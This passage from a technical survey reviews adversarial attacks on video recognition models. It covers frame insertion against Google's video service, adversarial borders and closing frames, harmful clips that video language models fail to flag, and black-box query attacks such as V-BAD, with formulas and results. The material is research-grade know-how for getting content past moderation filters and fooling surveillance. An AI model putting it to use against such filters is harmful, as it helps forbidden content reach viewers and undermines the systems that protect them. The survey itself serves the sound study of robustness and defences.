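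They inserted one photograph into a video every two seconds, which is one frame in 50 at 25 frames per second. In all twelve combinations, the service's most confident label described the photograph. The service had originally given a video about animals labels such as "wildlife" and "zoo". It labeled the video "Audi" with 98% confidence when they inserted the photograph of the car, and "pasta" with 99% when they inserted the one of the food. When they inserted a photograph every second, the labels of all the individual shots changed too.

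In *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) then worked out why such a small change had a large effect. They made a one-minute video that showed the same picture of a building in every frame. When they replaced the first frame of each second with a picture of a car, all the labels described a car. When they replaced any later frame of each second instead, all the labels described a building. The service also gave identical answers each time they submitted the same video. They concluded that the service analyzed only the first frame of each second, whatever the video's length, frame rate or format.

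Sparse sampling saves a lot of computation, and neighbouring frames are mostly alike. But at 25 frames per second, it left 96% of the video unread. The classifier labelled the frames it did read correctly, since they showed a car. The attack therefore needed neither gradients nor a substitute model, only some test queries to find out which frames the service sampled. Hosseini and colleagues also submitted videos made of conventional adversarial examples, but these did not fool the service. They had pointed out that video compression is likely to filter out such fine noise.

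Sampling explains only part of this result. When the photograph was inserted every two seconds, half of the frames that the service read still came from the original video, yet it returned labels only for the photograph. This is possibly because the photograph was the same each time while the original frames varied, so the photograph's labels had more consistent support. When the photograph was inserted even less often, some videos received labels for both the photograph and the original content.

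The inserted picture could also be faint. Hosseini and colleagues used a blend of 25% photograph and 75% original frame, and the service still labelled only the photograph. An attacker who just wanted wrong labels needed only to set a random 5% of the pixels in the first frame of each second to an extreme value, 0 or 255.

To attack shot detection, they used their own program as a substitute for Google's. It marked a new shot when the histogram (the number of pixels at each grey level) changed sharply from one frame to the next, and its results mostly matched Google's. They averaged the frames around each cut until the change fell below their program's threshold, and Google's service then also treated the entire video as a single shot. Conversely, brightening one frame of the building video by 10 out of 255 made the service report a shot change.

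To defend against inserted images, Hosseini and colleagues proposed choosing the frames at random while still reading one per second. An attacker who alters one frame in 25 would then control about 4% of the frames read instead of all of them. That is still 2.4 frames on average in a one-minute video, so the defense depends on the original frames outweighing the inserted ones. The researchers could not change Google's sampling, so they tested the idea by inserting the image at random positions instead. Even with two insertions per second, the service returned mostly the original labels and none for the image. All these results describe the service as it worked in March and April 2017.

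### Training a network to redraw the clip

Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz (2018), in *Targeted Nonlinear Adversarial Perturbations in Images and Videos*, trained a small network $P$ to turn a clip $x$ into an adversarial version $P(x)$. The attacker trains $P$ from scratch for each clip, whereas the generator of July 2018 turned random numbers into one pattern for all videos.

The target was I3D, trained on Kinetics, and the attack is white-box. Write $M_{k_1}$ to $M_{k_5}$ for the probabilities of the five classes that I3D originally ranked highest. The attacker solves

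$$\min_P \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{5} M_{k_i}\big(P(x)\big) + \lambda\,\|x-P(x)\|_1.$$

Lowering five probabilities instead of one prevents trivial switches between similar classes. Penalising the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, favours leaving most values almost untouched. Unlike the L2,1 norm in the attack by Wei and colleagues, the L1 norm does not group values by frame, so the changes can be scattered over the whole clip.

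Wei and colleagues chose a separate number to add to each value of the frames they perturbed. The network $P$ has only 2,214 parameters, in nine convolutional layers of three channels each, and applies the same filters everywhere. Its effect on a pixel depends on the surrounding pixels, up to nine away in each direction, and on up to nine frames before and after. It can therefore blur a movement or fade a colour, but it can't place an arbitrary value at an arbitrary point. The result still equals $x+\delta$, with $\delta = P(x)-x$, so an additive attack could have produced the same video, but the two methods differ in which perturbations their searches are likely to find.

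I3D mislabelled all five clips that Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz altered, though five clips are too few to estimate a fooling rate. "Scuba diving" became "smoking hookah" with 99.5% confidence, and "mowing lawn" became "tobogganing" with 99.8%. I3D had already labelled a clip of someone drinking beer as "tasting beer" before the attack, so only four labels went from right to wrong.

"Targeted" in the paper's title means the attacker fits $P$ to one image or clip. None of the five video attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label. Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz tried to force a chosen label only on a photograph of a dog. They made VGG-19 label it "polar bear", but the same method failed for "tabby cat" and "sea lion".

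Some of the altered clips are visibly blurred or faded, though Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz judged that people would still recognise the original actions. The network removed red from the diving scene and blue from the sky above a javelin thrower, and I3D then labelled the javelin clip as ice skating. They suggest that the pale field looked more like an ice rink and that the blurred diving scene looked more like smoke. If so, the attack worked partly by making the clips look slightly more like the wrong action.

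### Borders and closing frames

An attacker can also leave the original picture unchanged and put the adversarial pattern in a border around it. Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) added the same border to every frame of every video in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*. They had in mind someone who wants to get forbidden content past a video-sharing site's filter without spoiling the video.

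Żołna and colleagues computed the border much like other universal perturbations, with white-box gradient steps on batches of training clips. The border can take any valid colour, so only its width limits the attack. They tested it on a 3D convolutional network that takes 16-frame clips at 112 by 112 pixels. The table gives the network's accuracy on UCF-101, which was 85.95% without a border.

| Border width | Adversarial border | Random colours | Black |
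|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 65.77% | 82.57% | 84.94% |
| 2 pixels | 22.12% | 80.53% | 84.73% |
| 3 pixels | 9.45% | 81.11% | 84.75% |
| 4 pixels | 2.05% | 79.74% | 84.59% |

Black and random borders had little effect, so the attack's success comes almost entirely from the computed pattern. Because the border doesn't change between frames, it must act through the classifier's response to appearance, as the repeated frame of July 2018 does.

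Żołna and colleagues did not measure transfer to other models. They report an average success rate of 99.66% for targeted attacks with a four-pixel border, but this figure is for ImageNet photographs, not videos. They also used photographs to test whether the attack still works if the system shrinks the framed picture back to its original size. Shrinking raised accuracy only from 0.1% to 1.19% with a four-pixel border, but from 10.53% to 56.12% with a one-pixel border.

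In December 2019, *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* moved the pattern to the end of the video. The attacker takes 24 frames, adds two black frames with the words "thanks for watching" and perturbs only those two. The attacker also adds two more frames from the original to bring the clip to 28, the number the tested classifiers take. The table gives the fooling rates on UCF-101 clips that the models classified correctly before the attack.

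| Model attacked | Separate perturbation for each video | Universal perturbation | Computed on the five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D-ResNet | 100% | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| I3D-Inception | 99.5% | 69.3% | 2.0% |
| CNN+LSTM | 100% | 47.1% | 77.6% |
| C3D | 97.3% | 98.1% | 20.8% |
| ResNet3D | 95.1% | 96.6% | 6.4% |
| P3D | 100% | 98.4% | 59.0% |

The universal perturbations were 8 to 16 times as large as those computed for single videos, which helps explain how they matched the single-video perturbations on four of the models. They were less reliable on HMDB-51, where they fooled I3D-Inception on only 2.3% of videos.

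*Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* claims strong transfer between models, but the last column supports this for two or three of the six. On the left-out models, the added frames did better than perturbations on the original frames, which did not fool four of the six on any video. For targeted attacks, perturbing the original frames often worked better. The added frames produced the chosen label on 27.4% to 98.1% of UCF-101 videos, depending on the model, compared with 61.6% to 98.1% for perturbations on the original frames.

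The paper's explanation is that identical closing frames make all videos look more alike to the classifier, which pushes them towards a decision boundary. It illustrates this with a diagram but does not measure it. It also shows a clip that keeps its label when the closing frames are unperturbed, but does not report how often unperturbed frames change the label. Without a control like the black border, it is hard to tell how much the title card itself contributes.

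In the experiments, the added frames always fell inside the one clip that the model classified. A two-minute video at 25 frames per second would have about 107 clips, and the added frames would affect only the last one. A service that read one frame per second would probably miss them. The attacker could add a longer ending or repeat the frames elsewhere, but the published fooling rates do not cover either case.

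### What a viewer would notice

A norm of $\delta$ is of little use for comparing these alterations. A border or an extra frame has no counterpart in the original video to subtract from it, and *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* measures only the noise added to the title card, not the card itself. The four studies use example frames or argument to assess visibility, and none reports a test with viewers.

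| Alteration | Extent | What a viewer would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted photograph | 1 frame in 25 or 50 | A brief flash every one or two seconds, weaker if blended |
| Learned transformation | Potentially every frame | Blur and faded colours |
| Border | About 13% of the framed picture at width 4 | A strip of unchanging coloured dots |
| Closing frames | 2 frames out of 28 | A title card too brief to read |

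Hosseini and colleagues argue that people need about 50 milliseconds to take in an image, longer than a single frame lasts. But viewers who cannot identify a photograph may still notice a flash, especially if it recurs every second. The blended version seems more likely to go unnoticed.

The four-pixel border is more noticeable than its width suggests because the classifier works on small pictures. If a service shrank a 1080-pixel-high video to the same input size, the attacker would need a border about 36 pixels wide on each side. The closing frames are also too brief to pass for an ordinary "thanks for watching" card. Two frames last 80 milliseconds, and a convincing card would need many more to stay on screen long enough to read.

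### Does an attack have to be invisible?

An upload filter usually classifies a video before any human moderator sees it, and often no moderator ever does. The people who watch it later may have chosen to, and a coloured border will not necessarily make them report it. Żołna and colleagues therefore required only that the border not distract viewers and that the video keep all its content. This requirement suits an uploader trying to evade the filter better than a limit of 10 out of 255 on the change to each pixel. A faint perturbation on every frame is harder for people to notice, but being noticed may pose no risk to the uploader, and compression may destroy the perturbation.

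If someone watches the surveillance screens, an attacker has fewer options than someone uploading a video. A border on one camera's picture would stand out beside the others, flashing photographs would attract attention, and a live stream has no end at which to add frames. The attacker therefore has good reason to prefer the faint patterns of Li and colleagues, though even those can produce labels that make an operator suspicious. If nobody watches until the software raises an alarm, the attacker has as much freedom as the uploader.

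The better reason to keep changes small is that programs can easily find large ones. A platform can crop the edges of a video or ignore its last second. Inserted photographs caused Google's service to report 60 shots in the one-minute building video. A filter could treat such a high count as suspicious, although fast-cut music videos might then cause false alarms. The attacker can disguise the change, however. Adding a penalty to the loss made the features of the closing frames about as similar to those of ordinary frames as ordinary frames are to one another, but it also lowered the fooling rate.

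Changes to the video must be limited in some way, or an attacker could "fool" a filter by uploading a different video. For moderation, the sensible condition is that viewers still receive the forbidden content. An obvious attack that meets this condition is still a real failure of the filter, even if it reveals less about the classifier than an invisible one.

### Harmful clips in plain view, 2025 and 2026

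In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) attacked models that answer questions about videos. They required the inserted material to be clear to human viewers and ruled out single-frame flashes. They replaced four seconds of each harmless video with violence, crime or pornography and asked five open models whether the video contained it. The models answered no for an average of 93% to 100% of the altered videos, depending on the model.

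In 2017, the attacker inserted harmless pictures at the frames the service sampled. Here the harmful clip can fall between sampled frames. A model that takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video samples one about every eight seconds, so it misses a four-second clip at a random position roughly half the time. Sampling alone cannot explain omission rates above 90%, so in many cases such a model must have received a harmful frame and still output "no".

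Cao and colleagues give two further reasons. The models merge neighbouring image features to save computation, which removes detail, and then rely more on language than on what remains of the picture. One model's image encoder recognised harmful content more often on its own than the full model did. The attacks that put harmful material in every frame also support this account, because frame sampling cannot miss it. Average omission rates were 71% to 99% with a small picture in the corner, a fifth of the frame's height and width, and 76% to 100% with a half-transparent overlay across the whole frame.

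Even when a model answered "yes", it had not always found the clip. One model, asked when the crime occurred in a video lasting 2 minutes 39 seconds, answered 102 minutes 58 seconds.

Random sampling, the 2017 remedy, would not solve this problem. Sixteen frames chosen at random from two minutes have only about a 42% chance of including any of the four seconds, slightly less than evenly spaced frames. Random sampling prevents an attacker from predicting which frames the model will read, but a short clip can still be missed by chance. Reading more frames would make that less likely but would not prevent the later loss of detail.

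Defences designed for adversarial perturbations do little better. Zhu, Song and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2025 study, tested eleven such defences in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (2026), using five models, five attacks and three kinds of harmful content. In the vast majority of the 825 combinations, the models detected less than 10% of the harmful videos. The choice of defence mattered less than the model, the attack or the kind of content.

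These defences clean only the frames the model has selected, so they cannot recover any it skipped. Zhu and colleagues call the skipping of harmful frames omission. They distinguish it from suppression, in which harmful frames reach the model but their content is lost during processing. When every frame contained harmful material, they traced the loss to the stage that compresses the image features. VideoPure, a defence made for video, uses the movement between neighbouring frames to remove perturbations. It did no better than the image defences because the sampled frames were too far apart for it to follow the movement.

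## April 2019: attacking with only the model's top score

In April 2019, Jiang and colleagues at Fudan University and the University of Melbourne published V-BAD, an attack that uses only the target model's top label and its probability. It makes many slight changes to a video and estimates the gradient from how the probability changes. V-BAD made two classifiers mislabel every test video after an average of 197 to 3,642 queries, depending on the classifier and dataset. Forcing a chosen wrong label took about 34,000 to 84,000 queries and succeeded on 93.1% to 100% of videos.

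V-BAD was the first attack to estimate a video model's gradient from its scores. Jiang and colleagues call it the first black-box attack on video models, but Hosseini and colleagues had queried Google's service in 2017, and Inkawhich and colleagues had tested transfer from a substitute model in November 2018.

### One step of the attack

V-BAD repeatedly finds rough directions for changing the video, divides them into patches, estimates a weight for each patch and updates the video.

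The directions come from ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169, three public image networks trained on ImageNet. For each frame, the attacker computes how to move each network's internal features towards those of random noise or, in a targeted attack, a frame from the target class. The attacker keeps only the sign of each value and averages the results over the three networks. A random mask on the features varies the directions from step to step. None of this requires querying the target model.

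The attacker then divides each frame into a grid of 8 by 8 patches. A 32-frame clip has 2,048 patches, compared with 4,816,896 values if the frames are 224 by 224 pixels. Each patch gets one weight, which keeps the patch's directions if it is positive and reverses them all if it is negative.

To estimate the weights, Jiang and colleagues use natural evolution strategies, or NES, a method for estimating a gradient from a function's values alone. Let $\ell$ be a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to success, and let $U$ be the array that turns a list of patch weights into a change to the video. The attacker draws 24 lists of random weights, $\delta_1$ to $\delta_{24}$, and tries each list and its negative, which takes 48 queries. The estimate is

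$$\hat v = \frac{1}{48\,\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{24} \delta_k\Big[\ell(x+\sigma U\delta_k)-\ell(x-\sigma U\delta_k)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the trial changes. If a list raises the loss and its negative lowers it, the difference in brackets is positive and the list counts towards the estimate. If the opposite happens, it counts against. With enough lists, the random parts cancel and the average approaches the true gradient with respect to the weights. In the experiments, V-BAD first replaces the losses with values based on their rank, so the estimate departs somewhat from this formula.

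Finally, the attacker takes a PGD step:

$$x^{t} = \Pi\big(x^{t-1} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(U\hat v)\big).$$

Because this step uses only signs, the size of a weight has no effect. The 48 queries determine whether to follow or reverse the image networks' directions for each patch. The published pseudocode for the targeted attack leaves out the sign function, so in that version larger weights would produce larger changes.

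### Starting from a video of the target class

In an untargeted attack, the correct label stays on top until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can see its probability throughout. A targeted attack needs the probability of the chosen wrong label, which the attacker can't see while another label is on top. Jiang and colleagues therefore start with a different video that already has the target label and gradually turn it into the original.

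Jiang and colleagues first let each value differ from the original by up to 1, the whole range, so any video is allowed. They then lower the limit in small steps to 0.05. If a value is 0.2 in the original and 0.9 in the starting video, clipping brings it down to at most 0.7 once the limit reaches 0.5, and to at most 0.25 by the end. In their example, the final video shows bowling, but the model still labels it "writing on board".

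Each reduction in the limit brings back more of the original content, so the gradient steps have to compensate. If the video still gets the target label after a step under the tighter limit, the attacker accepts the new video. Otherwise, the attacker tries the same step under the old limit, and if that also fails, keeps the previous video and estimates the gradient again. When more than half of the attempts lose the target label, the attacker halves the step size. After failing 100 times to tighten the limit, the attacker tries smaller reductions.

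### Projecting the gradient onto the patches

Write $g$ for the true gradient of the loss with respect to the video. For each patch $m$, let $u_m$ be an array that contains the image networks' directions inside the patch and zeros elsewhere, scaled to an L2 norm of 1. Raising the patch's weight $v_m$ moves the video along $u_m$, so by the chain rule the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_m} = u_m^\top g.$$

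With perfect estimates of these rates, the combined direction would be

$$\hat g = \sum_m u_m\,(u_m^\top g).$$

Each term is the projection of the gradient $g$ onto one patch's direction. Because the patches do not overlap, their directions are perpendicular, so the sum $\hat g$ is the projection of $g$ onto the space of directions the attacker can build by weighting patches. No other direction in that space is closer to the gradient. If every value were its own patch, $\hat g$ would equal $g$.

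Take a video with only four values, a gradient of $(2, 1, -1, 3)$ and two patches of two values each. Suppose the image networks give the signs $(1, 1, -1, 1)$. Then

$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0,0), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,0,-1,1).$$

The rates are $3/\sqrt2$ and $4/\sqrt2$. Multiplying each by its direction gives

$$\hat g = (1.5,\ 1.5,\ -2,\ 2).$$

All four signs are correct. The cosine between the two vectors, the same measure as the normalised correlation in the July 2018 study, is

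$$\frac{g\cdot\hat g}{\|g\|_2\,\|\hat g\|_2} = \frac{12.5}{\sqrt{15}\,\sqrt{12.5}} \approx 0.91.$$

If the image networks get every sign in a patch wrong, the projection doesn't change. If they gave $(-1,-1)$ for the first patch, the rate would be $-3/\sqrt2$, and multiplying it by the reversed direction would again give $(1.5, 1.5)$. Getting only some of the signs wrong is worse. With the signs $(1,-1)$, the first patch's projection would be $(0.5,-0.5)$, whose second value has the wrong sign.

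### Why a very poor estimate was enough

Jiang and colleagues compared V-BAD's estimates with the true gradient in 20 runs on 50 videos from UCF-101. The average cosine was 0.0047, far below the 0.91 in the example.

In a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, each patch has 2,352 values instead of two, and a single weight can only keep or reverse them all together. The example also assumes perfect weights, while V-BAD has to estimate 2,048 of them from 24 random lists. For $M$ unknowns and $n$ random directions, the expected cosine is about

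$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+M}},$$

which is 0.11 here, before taking into account what the patches lose.

By the same formula, 24 random directions over all 4,816,896 values would give an expected cosine of 0.0022. V-BAD's patches and image networks about double that. Since the cosine grows with the square root of $n$, random directions would need about four times as many queries per step to match V-BAD. For a version that estimates every pixel separately and uses 96 queries, the formula predicts 0.0032, close to the 0.0030 that Jiang and colleagues measured.

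A cosine of 0.0047 means a step is only slightly better than a random one. If all components of the gradient had the same size, about 50.2% of the signs would be correct. In a clip this large, correct signs would still outnumber wrong ones by about 22,000, so the loss should fall a little.

Repeating the step improves the result because the errors differ between steps and partly cancel, while the small correct part adds up. If the gradient stayed the same and the errors were independent, the sum of 100 estimates would have a cosine of about 0.047. In a linear model with equal gradient components, this sum would have 4.7% of the effect of the best perturbation within the same budget. With a budget of 0.05, that equals the effect of a perfect white-box perturbation of about 0.0024 per value, or 0.6 on the 255 scale. Inkawhich and colleagues fooled most clips with a setting of 0.005, though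 on a different model. A budget of 0.05 is therefore large enough for the attack to work even if most of it is wasted. The estimate is rough because real gradients change along the way and clipping removes part of the accumulated perturbation.

Before the correction, the image networks' directions had an average cosine of −0.00027 with the true gradient, meaning they pointed slightly the wrong way. Jiang and colleagues call this a large negative value and suspect a wide gap between image and video models. Its magnitude is smaller than that of a single random pattern of this length, typically about 0.0005 in either direction. But over 1,000 runs random patterns should nearly cancel out, and in the same test they averaged −0.00002, so the slight opposition may be real. The attack still works because the weights can reverse any patch. It depends on the signs within a patch being right relative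 to one another, which an average over the whole video doesn't measure.

### Results on I3D and CNN+LSTM

Jiang and colleagues attacked an I3D model and a CNN+LSTM model, both taking only colour frames. They used 32-frame clips from UCF-101 and HMDB-51 and 64-frame clips from Kinetics-400. They randomly chose one test video per class that the target model classified correctly, and for targeted attacks they also chose the wrong label at random. The attack could change each colour value by at most 0.05, or about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. They stopped any attack that had not succeeded after 300,000 queries. The query averages cover only successful attacks.

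| Model | Dataset | Targeted success | Queries, targeted | Queries, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | UCF-101 | 98.0% | 60,687 | 3,642 |
| I3D | HMDB-51 | 96.8% | 34,260 | 1,152 |
| I3D | Kinetics-400 | 100% | 54,528 | 1,012 |
| CNN+LSTM | UCF-101 | 93.1% | 84,294 | 784 |
| CNN+LSTM | HMDB-51 | 98.0% | 44,944 | 197 |
| CNN+LSTM | Kinetics-400 | 97.0% | 70,897 | 293 |

All the untargeted attacks succeeded. At one query per second, the easiest would take just over three minutes on average and the hardest targeted attack more than 23 hours.

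Some of the percentages do not match the described samples. With one video for each of the 51 classes of HMDB-51, a success rate can be 96.1% or 98.0% but not 96.8%. The targeted success rates on Kinetics-400, including those of the baselines, are all whole percentages, which would be a coincidence with 400 videos but expected with 100.

The CNN+LSTM model is much easier to fool than I3D when any wrong label will do, but harder when the attacker wants a particular one. Jiang and colleagues attribute its resistance to targeted attacks to its lower accuracy, for example 76.3% against 91.3% on UCF-101. The I3D results don't support this explanation, because targeted attacks on I3D needed fewer queries on HMDB-51, where it is much less accurate (63.7%), than on UCF-101. HMDB-51 also has half as many classes, so accuracy is not the only difference between the two datasets.

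These tests gave the attacker more precision than an ordinary video service would. Jiang and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.001 for untargeted attacks and 0.000001 for targeted ones, small enough to keep the target label on top while they tested changes. Neighbouring brightness levels in 8-bit video are 0.0039 apart, so saving the trial videos in that format would round away most or all of the changes. The attacker needs a service that accepts unrounded pixel values and returns probabilities with many decimal places. Larger trial changes might work, but the published query counts do not apply to them.

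### What each component contributes

Jiang and colleagues replaced one part of V-BAD at a time to see which parts matter, and tested the variants on 20 classes of UCF-101. The last column below also includes the failed attacks, counting each as 300,000 queries.

| Variant | Success | Queries, successes only | Queries with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full V-BAD | 100% | 49,797 | 49,797 |
| One image network instead of three | 100% | 57,361 | 57,361 |
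| Random signs as directions | 95% | 107,499 | about 117,000 |
| The same sign everywhere | 70% | 51,786 | about 126,000 |
| Random groups of pixels as patches | 100% | 77,881 | 77,881 |
| Finite differences instead of NES | 70% | 61,585 | about 133,000 |

Directions from just one image network roughly halve the number of queries compared with random signs. Adding the other two networks reduces the number further, but by less, and some of that reduction could be due to chance because the test used 20 videos.

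Using the same sign everywhere fails on 30% of the videos, probably the harder ones. On the rest, it is almost as efficient as the full method and, as Jiang and colleagues note, needs about half as many queries as random signs. But that average leaves out the failures, and counting them makes the same-sign version slightly worse than random signs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fixed directions can get the attack stuck because it never explores alternatives.

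Grouping pixels at random takes 56% more queries than using square patches. Perturbations from image networks contain local patterns, and a square patch keeps or reverses such a pattern as a whole. A random group mixes unrelated parts of the frame. The finite-difference method, which tests weights separately instead of changing them all at once, performs worst. Jiang and colleagues adjusted its number of patches so that both methods used a similar number of queries per update.

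### Were the baselines fair?

Both baselines are the researchers' own adaptations of image attacks, built inside the V-BAD framework. P-BAD treats every pixel as a patch and estimates the gradient with NES. It is close to the image attack it represents, because giving every pixel the same initial direction has no effect when each pixel has its own weight. P-BAD uses 96 queries per step instead of 48.

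SR-BAD differs more from the image attack it was based on, which used random groups of pixels and finite differences. Jiang and colleagues replaced finite differences with NES, which probably helped the baseline, given how poorly finite differences did in the component test. Still, neither baseline shows how the original attacks, with their own settings, would have performed on video.

Against I3D, V-BAD did modestly better than SR-BAD. Its targeted attacks needed 11% to 16% fewer queries, and their success rates were at most two percentage points higher. The gap was larger against CNN+LSTM on UCF-101, where V-BAD succeeded on 93.1% of videos, P-BAD on 60.4% and SR-BAD on 45.5%. Untargeted attacks on the same model and dataset took 784 queries with V-BAD, 8,674 with SR-BAD and 12,628 with P-BAD.

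The CNN+LSTM target processes its frames with ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet. One of the attacker's three networks is ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same design, also trained on ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues attribute the large lead to this similarity. Someone attacking an unknown commercial model may not have a network so similar to it, so the results on I3D better indicate how much image networks help in general.

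P-BAD's results also weaken one of the paper's reasons for developing V-BAD. Jiang and colleagues expected video attacks to need about a hundred times as many queries as image attacks because video inputs are larger. They said attacks on ImageNet usually take around 100,000 queries, but P-BAD, which uses no video-specific shortcut, needed only 62,744 to 159,723 for its successful targeted attacks on video.

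A year later, *Motion-Excited Sampler* provided an outside test of V-BAD, comparing it with the paper's own method and with an image attack based on "bandit" optimisation, extended to video. Attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.03 and a limit of 60,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries for untargeted attacks on I3D, counting each failure as 60,000, with success rates in brackets.

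| Dataset | Extended image attack | V-BAD | *Motion-Excited Sampler* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2 | 968 (100%) | 7,239 (97.7%) | 592 (100%) |
| HMDB-51 | 4,549 (99.8%) | 5,064 (100%) | 3,915 (100%) |
| Kinetics-400 | 3,697 (99.0%) | 4,047 (99.8%) | 2,717 (99.0%) |
| UCF-101 | 10,590 (89.1%) | 8,819 (97.0%) | 4,748 (98.0%) |

On three of the four datasets, the image attack needed fewer queries than V-BAD. One likely reason is that it carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next, while V-BAD resets all its weights to zero. V-BAD again did best when the target was built on an image network. Against TSN, which runs an image network on selected frames, V-BAD needed fewer queries than the image attack on three of the datasets, including 2,623 compared with 6,149 on Kinetics-400.

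### Motion, geometry and reinforcement learning, 2020 to 2025

Later score-based attacks looked for better random directions to test. *Motion-Excited Sampler* rearranges random noise according to the motion in the video, so that pixels that move in the same way receive the same noise. Each step takes three queries, two to estimate the gradient and one to check the label. On a subset of UCF-101, attacks on I3D needed 6,876 queries with this noise, 15,798 with separate noise for each frame and 22,908 with the same noise in every frame. Replacing the real motion with artificial patterns raised the number to at least 11,471, so the benefit comes from the video's actual movement.

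The method uses more information than V-BAD. Its loss compares the raw scores of the top two classes, while V-BAD's attacker sees only the top class. When the method used a loss that needs only the correct class's probability, it took 17,362 queries on UCF-101 and succeeded on 80% of videos. V-BAD did better in the main test, with 8,819 queries and 97.0% success, although the samples of videos differ. Changing the loss made much less difference on Kinetics-400.

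Four of the researchers behind the July 2018 attack on live feeds, including its first author, Shasha Li, later co-wrote *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021). Their geometric method, GEO-TRAP, generates one frame of random noise, then shifts and enlarges or shrinks it for each frame of the clip. These changes take three numbers per frame, so for a 16-frame clip at 112 by 112 pixels, the attacker draws 37,680 random numbers instead of 602,112. Li, Aich and colleagues argue that motion in the clean video is not necessarily the best motion for a perturbation.

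With changes of up to 10 out of 255, GEO-TRAP's untargeted attacks averaged 521 to 3,315 queries on Jester and 1,547 to 17,716 on UCF-101, depending on the model. The motion-based attack took 1,906 to 6,269 queries on Jester and 4,673 to 20,369 on UCF-101. For targeted attacks, GEO-TRAP needed 6,198 to 41,294 queries on Jester and 21,878 to 141,629 on UCF-101. Its loss for untargeted attacks also uses the top two probabilities. Li and colleagues did not test V-BAD again because the motion-based attack had already outperformed it in the 2020 study.

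Query counts also vary a lot by chance. When Li and colleagues repeated one targeted attack on I3D five times, GEO-TRAP's average ranged from 5,758 to 11,782 queries. Moderate differences between methods, such as V-BAD's lead of 11% to 16% over SR-BAD, would be more convincing with repeated runs.

In June 2025, *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* presented an attack that learns where to perturb a video. It trains two programs, called agents, and rewards them when the target model's confidence falls. One selects frames, and the other selects a large patch in each frame and then a smaller patch within it. After the attack succeeds, the method removes any unnecessary changes. The table compares the average queries and success rates of its three types of distortion with those of earlier attacks on UCF-101.

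| Model | V-BAD | Motion-based | GEO-TRAP | Learned agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 2,803 (84%) | 5,187 (83%) | 3,782 (88%) | 306–865 (84–94%) |
| TSN | 2,450 (84%) | 4,744 (78%) | 3,782 (75%) | 373–3,243 (91–96%) |
| C3D | 4,890 (75%) | 8,132 (62%) | 7,045 (75%) | 1,783–2,829 (81–96%) |

Here V-BAD needs fewer queries than both of the methods that were supposed to have improved on it, and the same is true for these three models on HMDB-51. The target models, the size of the perturbations and the information available to the attacker can all change how these attacks rank, so no single ranking is reliable. The agents need few queries per video, but training them also takes queries because they learn from the target's confidence scores. Someone altering thousands of videos can spread the training queries across them, but for a single video V-BAD may need fewer queries in total.

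In the same comparison, two attacks that perturb only selected frames took 8,529 and 10,657 queries against TSM on UCF-101, several times as many as V-BAD. This gives little support to the objection in *TenAd* that V-BAD wastes queries by perturbing every frame. However, one of the two attacks, from *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019), searches using predicted labels, which contain less information than probabilities.

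*Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (2022) considers label-only attacks more practical than score-based ones, because many services do not return full confidence scores. V-BAD needs only the top score, so this limitation affects it less than it affects successors that compare two classes. *FeatureFool* (2025) describes an attack that uses feature maps to fool video models without queries.

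## November 2019: attacking with only the predicted label

V-BAD needs the probability of the model's top label, but some services return only the label. In November 2019, *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, by Zhipeng Wei, Jingjing Chen and colleagues, introduced an attack whose main search for a perturbation uses only labels. To save queries, they perturbed only selected frames and regions, which reduced the median number of queries for untargeted attacks by 27% to 32%. But they chose the frames using the top label's probability, so that step needs more than the label. Zhipeng Wei's co-authors included the researchers who led the March 2018 attack and V-BAD. He later led the 2021 transfer study.

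### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Suppose a small change to a video lowers the model's probability for "bowling" from 90% to 87%. An attacker who sees probabilities knows that the change helped, but one who sees only labels gets "bowling" both times and learns only that the video hasn't crossed the decision boundary. A loss computed from labels is flat except where it jumps at the boundary, so the attacker can't use its slope to choose the next change.

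Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a way around this for images. Their method, Opt-attack, looks for the best direction in which to change the input. For a direction $\theta$, they define

$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : f\Big(x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\Big) \neq y\Big\},$$

the distance from $x$ to the nearest misclassified input in that direction. A targeted attack requires the label $t$ instead of any wrong label.

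Unlike the label, this distance usually changes smoothly. If the boundary is a straight line 3 units away, an attacker who sets off at 60 degrees to the shortest route reaches it after 6 units. At 50 degrees, the distance is about 4.7 units, so turning towards the shortest route measurably shortens the distance.

The attacker starts with a second video $\hat x$ that the model labels differently and sets $\theta = \hat x - x$, so moving from $x$ in the direction $\theta$ is guaranteed to reach a misclassified video. The attacker takes coarse steps to find an interval that contains the boundary, then halves it with each further query. Ten queries narrow an interval of 8 units to less than 0.01.

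To improve the direction, the attacker adds a small random change $\beta u$ and measures the distance again:

$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u.$$

If the change makes the distance longer, the attacker moves the opposite way. Cheng and colleagues average this estimate over 20 random directions. Measuring each distance takes several queries. At ten queries per distance, one estimate would take about 200 queries, compared with 48 for V-BAD.

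### Ranking the frames

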